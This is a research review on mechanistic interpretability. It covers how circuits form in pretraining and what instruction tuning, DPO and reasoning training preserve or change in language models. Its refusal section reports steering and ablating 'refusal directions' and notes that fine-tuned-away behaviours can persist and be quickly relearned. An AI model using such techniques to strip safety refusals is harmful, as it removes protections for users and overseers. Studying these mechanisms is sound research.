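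$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j)}$$

In an induction head, the query q depends on the current token, while the key k_i depends on what the previous-token head wrote at position i. The induction head therefore cannot match tokens until the previous-token head works, and a standard one-layer model cannot contain the circuit.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) found that induction heads formed early in training, within a short window, in every model studied with more than one layer. In the same window, the training loss had a bump and the models acquired most of their in-context learning, measured as the difference in loss between tokens early and late in a text. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), puts the window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens.

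To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They built the previous-token head's contribution into the attention calculation, so that an induction head could work without a previous-token head. One-layer models then developed in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models developed it earlier. This is good evidence that the lack of a previous-token head had been holding the ability back. However, the case that induction heads explain most in-context learning is stronger for small models than for large ones.

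*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses 19 numbers to describe a minimal transformer, three of which make up an induction head. The loss dropped as those three grew. When the researchers allowed only those three to change, the head formed slightly sooner, so its formation didn't depend on changes in the other 16.

In larger toy models, the induction circuit can replace a simpler method. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), accuracy on a synthetic task jumped to 99.99% when induction heads formed in the second layer. Cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output lowered the finished model's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, but those heads had contributed to the answers earlier in training.

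In one study, induction heads formed by about 5 billion training tokens, while in another, most induction features in Pythia-6.9B appeared after 20 billion. The studies used different models, which may explain the gap. It could also arise because one general copying head can serve many features, each tied to content that takes longer to learn.

The crosscoder may also exaggerate the delay. In the smaller Pythia model, Ge and colleagues found several features that fire on long stretches of repeated text, each active in a different part of training. From step 2,000 (about 4 billion tokens) onwards, exactly one of them was active at nearly every checkpoint. The concept had probably existed since about the time induction heads form, but the crosscoder had split it into several features with different start times. Larger dictionaries split it into more features. The researchers saw this splitting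 only rarely, mainly in features that fire very often.

### The same algorithm with different parts

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues conclude in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) that different attention heads can take over a step in a circuit during training while the circuit's overall algorithm stays the same.

Ge and colleagues saw something similar among features. In "The teachers near the desk are", a model has to match the verb to "teachers" and ignore "desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the phrase between subject and verb or the end of that phrase. Three of these later features took turns as the largest contributor to the right answer. Removing a few tens of features was enough to break this ability, and keeping only a few tens was enough to preserve it. (For a harder task, working out who receives something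 in a sentence with two names, the top features were necessary but not sufficient.)

If fine-tuning changes which heads belong to a circuit, the model may still be running the same algorithm, since pretraining can also change a circuit's heads without changing its algorithm.

### When a feature starts to matter

A decoder norm shows that a feature is present, but the model may not use it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured use directly. They gave three models with about 1 billion parameters each (Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM) the beginnings of sentences with one right and one wrong continuation, such as "The octopi", followed by "have" or "has". For each feature, they estimated how much this quantity would change if they set the feature to zero:

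$$m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{right})$$

The change is the feature's indirect effect, IE. Comparing three checkpoints, they then calculated the share of the feature's total effect that falls at each checkpoint c:

$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{|\text{IE}_1| + |\text{IE}_2| + |\text{IE}_3|}$$

In Pythia, a feature for prepositions had importance scores of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens, so it mattered almost only at the last checkpoint. The importance of a feature for the word ending "-ans" fell from 0.53 to 0.33 to 0.15 over the same checkpoints.

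Pythia's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from near chance at 128 million training tokens to above 90% at 4 billion. At 1 billion tokens (about step 500, before the turning point that Ge and colleagues found), many of the important features detected specific tokens. At 4 billion (about step 2,000), some detected broader classes, such as plural nouns for people. Accuracy then stayed level, but new features kept gaining importance, including one for nouns formed from verbs, so a model's internal structure can keep changing after its benchmark score levels off.

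BLOOM's features also became more abstract across languages during pretraining. After 6 billion training tokens, it often had separate features for the same grammatical role in different languages. By 341 billion, the most important features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese overlapped much more. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and most of the features Hindi shared with other languages were for punctuation and parentheses.

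Bayazit and colleagues estimated the features' effects from gradients, then checked the estimates by removing the top features. In one comparison of two early Pythia checkpoints, the estimated relative effect had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the results of removal, compared with 0.32 for relative decoder norms. The advantage was usually smaller, and in a few comparisons the norms did slightly better.

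The measure doesn't distinguish helpful features from harmful ones, or large effects from small ones. It also depends on a standard L1 crosscoder, which Minder and colleagues showed can shrink a weak feature to zero in one model. If this happens at an early checkpoint, the feature's estimated effect there is also zero, and the feature will seem to have become important later than it did.

### From copying tokens to matching meanings

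An induction head copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. A more flexible circuit copies the label that followed a similar sentence. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced this circuit in three trained models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their prompts contain labeled sentences followed by one that has no label yet. For example, every complaint is labeled "bar" and every compliment "foo".

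Writer heads in the middle layers add the class of each sentence, such as "complaint", to the activation at that sentence's label. Reader heads in the upper layers, acting at the end of the prompt, attend to labels whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy them. The readers are in effect induction heads that match on meaning. A separate signal, which Gao and Gao call the gate, indicates whether any label has occurred twice. Without this signal, the readers mostly attend to the first token of the prompt and favour no label.

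To see in what order this ability comes together, they tested six checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B and five of OLMo-2 7B:

| Behaviour | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a label that has occurred twice | From the first checkpoint (21 billion tokens) | From the first checkpoint (42 billion) |
| Usually withholds a label if none has occurred twice | Between 315 and 839 billion | Already at 42 billion |
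| Prefers the label with the matching class, even if none has occurred twice | Never | By 630 billion |

Both models trained on about 4 trillion tokens, so the 7B model acquired the last ability within the first 16% of its training. The dates are rough because each checkpoint was tested on only 30 prompts of each kind. Most of them also show only when a behaviour appeared, and the components behind it could have formed earlier.

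Gao and Gao argue that the circuit has to form in this order, since a model can't control copying before it can copy, or match classes before it has stored them. That makes sense for copying, but their own experiments suggest that the gate doesn't have to come before the readers. When they trained small models from scratch on a synthetic version of the task, all six runs learned to find the right label without developing a gate. A gate formed only when they changed the training data so that looking up a label was unhelpful unless some label had occurred twice. The order in OLMo-2 may therefore depend more on its training text than on logical necessity.

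### Do the dates hold for larger models?

Ge and colleagues also found the turning point near step 1,000 in two Pythia-160M models with different random seeds and in a small GPT-2 model. It still appeared when they used different text for the crosscoder or half as many checkpoints, and it appeared in most middle layers of Pythia-160M. However, all of these models are small and old by current standards, and the researchers examined only one layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

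Current training runs are much longer than Pythia's. Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, about 19 times as many. If most of its features also began to form after 2 billion tokens, that was 0.04% of the way through. If the starting point instead scales with the length of the run, they began to form 0.7% of the way through, as in Pythia, which would be about 38 billion tokens. Few public checkpoints could settle this. Ge and colleagues found no released checkpoints in the OLMo 2 or BLOOM families early enough to show the turning point.

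On either assumption, basic features form long before post-training starts. The results from OLMo-2 suggest that circuits that combine several steps can take hundreds of billions more tokens to form, and that a smaller model may never form them.

### The shape of the activation space

Instead of following individual features, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions a model's activations spread over. They ran 15,000 web texts through checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia and took the last layer's activation at the final token of each text. If p_i is the share of the variance that lies along the i-th principal direction, the effective rank is:

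$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr)$$

If the variance is spread evenly over 100 directions, the effective rank is 100. If one direction holds 90% of the variance and the other 99 share the rest evenly, the effective rank is about 2.2.

The loss falls fairly steadily in pretraining, but the effective rank goes down, up and down again. Li and colleagues divide the run into three phases:

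- **Warmup.** While the learning rate is still rising, the activations collapse onto a few directions, and the model's output is repetitive.
- **Entropy-seeking.** The effective rank grows two- to threefold. The model's predictions increasingly match the statistics of short phrases in the training data, usually of up to five tokens, and this match peaks near the end of the phase.
- **Compression-seeking.** The variance becomes concentrated again. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, comes in this phase.

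Later in its training, OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and compression.

A simplified linear model offers an explanation for compression. Frequent tokens get their own directions first. Rare tokens come later and must reuse existing directions, because the model has fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens. Gradient descent strengthens directions in proportion to their current strength, so the strongest grow fastest. Compression disappeared when all tokens were equally common, and also when the model had enough dimensions.

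Important features can lie outside a model's strongest directions. When Li and colleagues removed the top 10 directions from Pythia-1B and kept the rest, its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions was 0.849, compared with 0.838 for the intact model. Accuracy fell to 0.225, slightly worse than guessing among four answers, when they kept only those 10.

Work on a newer model also suggests that the overall geometry takes shape early. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many directions activations vary along around each text, and predicts this number from the text's grammar and wording. For the middle layer of Apertus-8B, the predictions explained 45% of the variation after 210 billion training tokens and 44% after 15 trillion. The proportion of common nouns was the most useful predictor at every checkpoint.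 The earliest available checkpoint was at 210 billion tokens, 1.4% of the run, so the pattern could have formed much earlier.

Li and colleagues also tracked the effective rank through the post-training of Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1. It rose during SFT and DPO, then fell during RL. After 2,400 steps of RL, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than the DPO model when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. The researchers interpret this as a sign that RL strengthens some existing behaviours and makes the model explore less.

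After fine-tuning on the same chat data, OLMo-2 1B checkpoints with more pretraining fitted that data better, but did no better on a different chat dataset. The effect of fine-tuning therefore depends on the amount of pretraining, even when the examples are identical.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the link between geometry and ability is a correlation, and they tracked effective rank through the stages of post-training in only one model. Effective rank also can't distinguish new features from old ones that have changed in strength, so its rise during SFT and DPO could mean that post-training added features or strengthened weak ones from pretraining.

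## What does instruction tuning preserve, and what does it change?

Du, Li and colleagues (*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, 2025) compared base and tuned models on factual knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence to find out which structures survive post-training.

Most of their results come from three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, a model tuned only with SFT, and an instruct model that went through every stage of post-training. The SFT model is Ai2's Tülu 3 and the instruct model is Meta's, so the SFT model is not an earlier stage of the instruct model. A difference between them could come from the two developers' data as easily as from the extra stages.

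### Facts and truth

To locate facts in the network, the researchers used activation patching on pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". After four solved examples, the model has to label the statement TRUE or FALSE. They copied one activation at a time from the true statement's run into the false one's, and for each they computed:

$$M = \log \frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

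A high value means that the answer depends on information in this activation. Repeating the swap at every layer and token shows where that information is.

Across seven datasets, the patching maps of the two tuned Llama models correlated with the base model's map at 0.979 to 0.998. The correlations were almost as high for Mistral 7B, except for one of −0.08. In that case, the SFT model gave TRUE a probability of 78% on false statements, so it did the task too badly for patching to locate anything. The maps also matched for facts taken from the SFT data.

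The design accounts for some of this agreement. Swapping an early activation at "Seattle" amounts to changing the word, and swapping the last activation before the answer amounts to changing the answer, so any model that can do the task will score high in both places. Du and colleagues also set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing. The remaining agreement is that information seems to travel from the city to the end of the prompt at a similar depth in each model.

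They then patched activations from one model into another. Base-model activations almost always worked in the tuned model, but tuned-model activations often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and develops new ones alongside them. This would explain the asymmetry, because the tuned model's later layers could still use the old representations, while the base model's later layers never learned to use the new ones. A mismatch in scale, like the one Minder and colleagues measured between two versions of Gemma, could also cause some of the failures.

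The evidence on truthfulness is stronger. Du and colleagues computed a truthfulness direction t for each model by subtracting its average activation on false statements from its average activation on true ones. Their probe estimated the probability that a statement with activation h is true as σ(h · t), where σ is the logistic function. They computed the direction from five datasets and tested it on a sixth.

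Probes trained on the base model classified the tuned Llama models' activations about as well as probes trained on the tuned models themselves. Their accuracies never differed by more than 4 percentage points, and the base model's probe was more accurate in 8 of 12 comparisons. On statements about inventors, for example, the base model's probe classified 92.2% of the instruct model's activations correctly, compared with 88.7% for the instruct model's own probe.

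Steering the instruct model with the base model's direction also gave nearly the same results as steering it with its own. The researchers added the direction to make a model call false statements true, or subtracted it to make the model call true statements false. They measured the effect as the change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), divided by the largest possible change. For example, if the difference goes from −0.9 to 0.7, the effect is 1.6/1.9, or 0.84. In the instruct model, effects ranged from 0.66 to 0.90 with the base model's direction and from 0.62 to 0.88 with the instruct model's own.

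The probes show that the tuned model's earlier layers still produce the signal, and steering shows that its later layers still respond to it. Truthfulness is therefore a clear case of structure that formed in pretraining and survived post-training. But the statements were short and uncontroversial, so the result may not extend to disputed claims or to falsehoods spread over a long text.

### Refusal

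Du and colleagues found the largest change in refusal. They built on work by Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses. This direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Adding it to the model's activations should make the model refuse harmless requests.

The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with that of either tuned Llama model. The table shows how often each model refused 100 harmless requests. A response counted as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

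| Model | No direction added | Base model's direction added | Own direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | 1% | 85% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | 3% | 27% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | 2% | 9% | 75% |

Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model differs from the others because it is more inclined to refuse in general, and that DPO reduced this inclination in the instruct model. But Meta's instruct model didn't start from Ai2's SFT model, so different training data is at least as plausible an explanation. The SFT model's direction made the instruct model refuse 98% of the harmless requests, so the two developers' training seems to have produced similar refusal signals.

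Some of the dissimilarity in Llama may come from the token position at which the researchers took each direction. They chose the position that worked best for each model: the fourth token from the end of the prompt in the base model, the second from the end in the SFT model and the last in the instruct model. This can't be the whole explanation, because they used the last token for every version of Qwen and Gemma, and the base models' directions were still much weaker.

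These results seem to conflict with *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), which argues that chat training often strengthens a refusal mechanism the base model already has. The researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%, while both refused about 3% of harmless requests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, steering the base model with the chat model's refusal direction raised its refusals of harmful requests to over 88%.

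Both studies used the same Qwen and Gemma models, but Kissane and colleagues put the chat model's direction into the base model, while Du and colleagues put the base model's direction into the chat model. Both results can be right. A base model's activations on harmful and harmless requests reflect differences in topic and tone as well as in how likely a refusal is, so its direction may contain only a weak refusal signal, mixed with much else. The chat model's direction may contain a strong one that both models respond to.

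The strength of the steering could also matter. Kissane and colleagues adjusted it, whereas Du and colleagues added each direction at its original length. Du and colleagues also ablated the base model's direction, where length makes no difference, to test whether refusals of harmful requests depend on it. Llama instruct and Gemma still refused 95% and 87% of the requests, compared with 98% before ablation, so their refusals mostly did not depend on that direction. Qwen's refusals largely did. Weak steering may therefore explain the Qwen result in the table, but Llama and Gemma probably rely on a signal that post-training changed. One chat-only feature in Minder and colleagues' crosscoder fires on harmful requests and may be part of such a signal.

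The source of the base models' refusals is less clear. Current pretraining data can contain chatbot transcripts. According to comments under the post, Gemma 2's developers also filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and Qwen 2's pretraining data included instruction data. LLaMA 1 7B is a better test because its web data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, or claimed not to understand. Its refusal directions also transferred less well. Pythia-12B, which trained on a public collection of ordinary text, refused 13%. With a system prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, although many of these refusals were also claims of incompetence. Some tendency to refuse evidently forms without chatbot transcripts, and a prompt can trigger it. The more fluent refusals of newer base models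 may well depend on the newer data.

Refusal training probably shapes a tuned model's refusal direction. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found that, in the instruct version of OLMo-2 1B, training on the first tokens of refusals changes activations in ways that partly match the model's refusal direction.

Pretraining can also affect refusal in ways that stay hidden after SFT. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six versions of a model, each trained on different data at the end of pretraining. After SFT, they scored within a few points of each other on refusal, general ability and instruction following. Their refusal rates then diverged after the same DPO training, and the version labelled "safety" refused harmful requests most consistently. These results measure behaviour, so they don't identify the internal difference that SFT left in place.

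### A circuit that gets stronger

Fine-tuning can also improve a skill by strengthening the circuit behind it. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how LLaMA 7B keeps track of objects. A prompt describes seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...") and ends with "Box F contains the". The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads that works in four steps:

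1. Heads at the first mention of "F" collect information about that part of the text.
2. Heads at the second "F" use this to detect the position of the right object.
3. Other heads carry the position to the last token.
4. The final group, which the researchers call value fetchers, attends to that position and copies "apple".

They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model. They replaced the output of each of the remaining attention heads with its average and left the MLPs unchanged.

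| Model | Further training | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic, small add-on weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored at most 1%. The old circuit therefore still worked after fine-tuning, and in the two arithmetic models it did better than the entire original model. To find which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues copied each head group's output from the arithmetic models into LLaMA. The value fetchers' output alone raised LLaMA's accuracy to that of the tuned models.

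Activations from a tuned model worked when inserted into the base model in Prakash and colleagues' tests, but often failed in Du and colleagues' tests. Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of selected heads, whereas Du and colleagues replaced the whole activation at a token, including everything else that post-training had changed. Training on arithmetic may also alter a model less than full post-training does.

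"Enhances" fairly describes the circuit's steps, which stayed the same, but its parts changed more. When the researchers searched for the circuit from scratch in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72, and the new heads did the same jobs as the old ones. Vicuna, the only one of the three models tuned as a general assistant, improved by just one point, so the study is better evidence about arithmetic training than about instruction tuning.

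### Old behaviour under new behaviour

Fine-tuning often aims to stop a behaviour, but the mechanism behind it may survive. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied this in small models whose abilities they could control. In one experiment, a model first learned to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a. Fine-tuning then taught it to count b's, using strings that often had exactly one more b than a. The model could get these strings right by counting the a's and adding one.

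When few pretraining examples involved b's, the model learned roughly this. It failed on strings without the pattern, and a probe could still read the number of a's from its activations. After the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons, the model went back to counting a's. They call this kind of small addition to an old ability a *wrapper*.

They also trained models to write short children's stories and then fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists. One tuned model wrote twists in 12% of its stories, the same as a control model that saw no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the tuned model wrote them 56% of the time and the control 31%. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 44%. This quick relearning suggests that fine-tuning had not deleted the ability. However, nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, so each was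 probably measured on only about 16 stories.

At a tenth of the pretraining learning rate, fine-tuning sometimes changed the underlying computation instead of only adding a wrapper around it. This rarely happened at a hundredth of the pretraining rate. Jain and colleagues' results are therefore good reason to expect wrappers after light fine-tuning, but weaker reason to expect them after the long post-training runs of current models.

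DPO seems to leave old mechanisms in place too, but it spreads its changes more widely. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used it to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

Here x is the incoming activation, and σ is a function that stays near zero unless its input is positive. The vector k_i determines when neuron i fires, and v_i is what it adds to the activation. The researchers trained a probe for toxicity and selected the 128 neurons whose v_i aligned most closely with the probe's direction. Many of these neurons promoted swear words or insults.

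After DPO on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The k_i and v_i of the toxic neurons hardly changed, but the neurons fired less because small changes across many earlier neurons had shifted x, so that k_i · x was less often positive. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO spreads its changes because, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, it penalises departures from the original model.

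In the later paper *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, show that these neurons account for only a small part of the improvement. They set the untuned model's 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. This produced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral 7B, and about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

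The rest of the reduction in toxicity came from small shifts across the MLPs. Some neurons that add a little toxicity fired less, while others whose vectors point away from toxicity fired more. The changes in slightly under half of all neurons increased toxicity, but the decreases from other neurons were larger in total. When Yang and colleagues patched all the neurons whose changes reduced toxicity, toxicity fell further than under DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as far in the other two models. The toxic neurons survive DPO, as Lee and colleagues found, but reducing their activation is a minor part of how DPO lowers toxicity, at least in the newer models.

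### Confidence

Post-trained models tend to be more confident in their answers than base models, and are often too confident. Du and colleagues looked for an explanation in *entropy neurons*, which sit in the last MLP layer. These neurons have large output vectors that favour no particular token. They affect the final normalisation step, which scales all token scores up or down together, making the model more or less certain without changing which token is most likely.

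Du and colleagues picked ten entropy neurons in each model, and eight to ten of them were the same in the base model and its tuned version. The shared neurons also had very similar weights. They conclude that entropy neurons can't account for the difference in confidence between base and tuned models.

That goes further than the evidence, because they identified and compared the neurons by their weights alone. The same comparison would have shown almost no change in GPT-2's toxic neurons, since DPO barely changed their weights even though their activity fell. Post-training could still change how much entropy neurons fire, and so affect the model's confidence. Testing this would require measuring their activations.

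### Similar activations, different features

If tuning changes activations only slightly, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the base model should still work on the chat model. Kissane and colleagues tested this in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024) by replacing the chat model's activations at a middle layer with an SAE's reconstruction and measuring how well the model still predicted text. For Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base model's SAE did almost as well as one trained on the chat model, though it needed more active features in Mistral.

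It failed on a small group of unusually large activations, fewer than 1% of the total, which occur mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. It also failed altogether on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed more than usual during chat training. For Mistral, training the SAE on 5 million more tokens fixed the problem with large activations, whereas training a new SAE took 800 million tokens.

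However, an SAE can still reconstruct activations well when some of its features fire differently than before. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured this with Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs that Google released for its Gemma 3 models. Chopra ran SFT on Gemma 3 1B separately for four tasks, keeping the SAEs fixed: logical inference between sentences, school mathematics, refusal of harmful requests, and tool use. The table compares the model before and after training on logical inference. A cosine similarity of 1 means no change in direction.

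| Layer (of 26) | Similarity of activations | Similarity of SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

The other tasks showed the same pattern. At layer 22, feature similarity was about 0.71 for both mathematics and refusal, and 0.873 for tool use, which had only 50 training examples.

The results in both columns can be right. Suppose an activation has one part of length 10 that is the same for every text, and another of length 2 that depends on the text. If fine-tuning rotates the second part by 90 degrees, the cosine similarity between the whole activations before and after is still 100/104, or 0.96. An SAE can largely ignore the constant part and respond only to the part that changed. Its features also have thresholds, so a small shift can switch a feature on or off.

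High similarity between activations is therefore weak evidence that tuning preserved the features inside them. This doesn't undermine the results on truthfulness, because Du and colleagues tested whether the truthfulness direction still worked in the tuned models. It is also consistent with the work of Prakash and Lee and their colleagues, who describe old mechanisms that became stronger or weaker, which would also change how strongly features activate. But Chopra did not test whether the altered features affect the model's answers. The starting model had also already gone through instruction tuning, so the numbers measure a further round of SFT, not the step from base model to assistant.

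Chopra also draws conclusions about which features change, but from very few examples. To find these features, Chopra shifted the original activations along the main directions of change and recorded which features switched on or off. Features related to code made up 40% of the list for logical inference at layer 22 (4 of 10) and 25% for mathematics (5 of 20), although neither task involves programming.

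Refusal training was the only task with more features on the list at layer 7 (30) than at layer 22 (10). Chopra infers from this that safety training acts mainly on early layers. But the method lists ten features for every direction that causes unusually many switches, so the result rests on only three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

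## Does reasoning training create new mechanisms or make better use of old ones?

Arithmetic training made LLaMA better at tracking objects by strengthening a circuit it already had. Reasoning training is a harder test of whether post-training reuses old structure, because reasoning models do things their base models rarely do. One example is backtracking, in which a model may write "Wait" partway through a problem, abandon its approach and try another.

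### An old signal with a new effect

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of backtracking in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's R1. They had this distilled model write solutions to 300 problems and used GPT-4o to mark where it backtracked. Then they ran both the distilled model and the base Llama model over these solutions.

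For each model, they subtracted the average activation over whole solutions from the average activation shortly before backtracking. Measuring worked best in layer 10 of 32, 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually at the start of the previous sentence. The two resulting steering directions, one from each model, had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

The base model's direction made the distilled model backtrack about as often as the distilled model's own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

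The truthfulness mechanism persisted through instruction tuning. The base model already produced the backtracking signal, but its later layers did not use it to change the model's line of reasoning. After training they did, which is what Ward and colleagues mean by repurposing.

The researchers also found that, at layer 10, the direction barely points towards the words "wait" or "but", so it probably represents something more abstract that comes before the decision to backtrack, rather than simply promoting those words. Steering with directions for other kinds of reasoning step had much less effect. Random noise also had some effect, which the researchers could not explain.

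The direction is only part of the mechanism. It is active in many places where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. The base model was also reading text that the distilled model had written, so it may not produce the same signal when it solves problems itself. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting the words "wait" and "hmm", so they would have missed a base model that changed its approach without using those words. They studied one pair of models and describe the result as an existence proof.

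More backtracking does not necessarily mean better reasoning. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) found self-correction in 21% to 55% of reasoning models' responses and 3% to 15% of ordinary instruct models' responses. They then sampled eight solutions to each of 250 mathematics problems from the reasoning and instruct versions of Qwen3-4B. On the same problem, the reasoning version was 27 percentage points more accurate when it corrected itself than when it didn't, while the difference for the instruct version was 8 points. Expressions of doubt also became more common with reasoning training, but in this test they made almost no difference to the reasoning version's accuracy.

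These results are correlational, and they compare reasoning models with instruct models, not base models. Still, they suggest that reasoning models may have learned to correct themselves at better moments as well as more often.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

If reasoning training mainly teaches a model when to use old abilities, a base model should improve a lot once something else controls when it uses them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2026) by building hybrids of base and reasoning models. They call the method constructive model diffing because it tries to reconstruct the difference between two models from interpretable parts.

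1. **Find the kinds of reasoning step.** The reasoning model writes solutions to about 12,000 exam questions. The researchers average its activations over each sentence and train a very small sparse autoencoder on them, with only 5 to 15 features in the versions they finally used. A language model then names each feature, for example "Applying Known Formulas".
2. **Train a steering vector for each kind.** The base model reads text written by the reasoning model. Wherever the two models predict different next tokens, the autoencoder identifies the kind of step. The researchers then train a vector for this kind so that adding it to the base model's activations makes the reasoning model's token more likely. A small network sets the strength.
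3. **Decide when to steer.** While the base model writes a new solution, the reasoning model reads along. If both predict the same next token, the base model writes it without any steering. If they disagree, the autoencoder picks a category from the reasoning model's activation.
4. **Steer the base model.** The hybrid adds the chosen vector to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token.

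The small autoencoders were fairly stable across random seeds. When Venhoff and colleagues trained one five times with different seeds, 93% of the features matched between runs, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large autoencoders.

They measured success as the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

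For instance, one 7-billion-parameter base model solved 63.9% of the competition math problems in MATH500. The reasoning model solved 87.6% and the hybrid 75.7%, so the hybrid closed about half of the gap.

The table shows all nine pairs. GSM8K contains school word problems, and the third test is another set of competition problems. The R1-Distill models learned by imitating R1. The Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models were trained with RL directly from the base model. QwQ was trained first by imitation, then with RL.

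| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other competition problems | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Distillation | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% | 12–16% |
| R1-Distill 8B | Distillation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% | 13–18% |
| R1-Distill 14B | Distillation | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 13–15% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% | 23–24% |
| ORZ 0.5B | RL | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% | 5–7% |
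| ORZ 1.5B | RL | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% | 5–9% |
| ORZ 7B | RL | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% | 6–7% |
| ORZ 32B | RL | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% | 12% |
| QwQ 32B | Distillation, then RL | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% | 22–29% |

The RL pairs recovered 76% of the gap on average, while steering about 5% to 12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for distillation, but this matches their results only if QwQ is included. The four purely distilled pairs average about 8.5%.

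Some researchers conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps that the base model already knows, while distillation adds new ones. This would make sense, since RL reinforces the model's own responses and distillation trains it to copy another model's.

The three 32B pairs are the easiest to compare because they share a base model, which solves 61% of MATH500, and their reasoning models all solve between 95% and 99%. The ORZ hybrid reached 82%, while the other two reached 66%. Neither the base model nor the size of the gap between the base and reasoning models can explain this difference.

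"RL teaches when, not how" does not describe the larger RL models very well on hard problems. The 7B and 32B hybrids recovered nearly all of the gain on school mathematics but only 49% to 60% on competition mathematics. RL may have added new steps that mostly matter on harder problems, or a few fixed vectors may be too crude to reproduce the existing steps.

### How much does the reasoning model contribute?

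The hybrid uses the fully trained reasoning model at every token to determine when to steer. At each token, the reasoning model has processed the whole solution so far and may have computed what should come next. The steering decisions could therefore pass on some of its reasoning as well as its timing.

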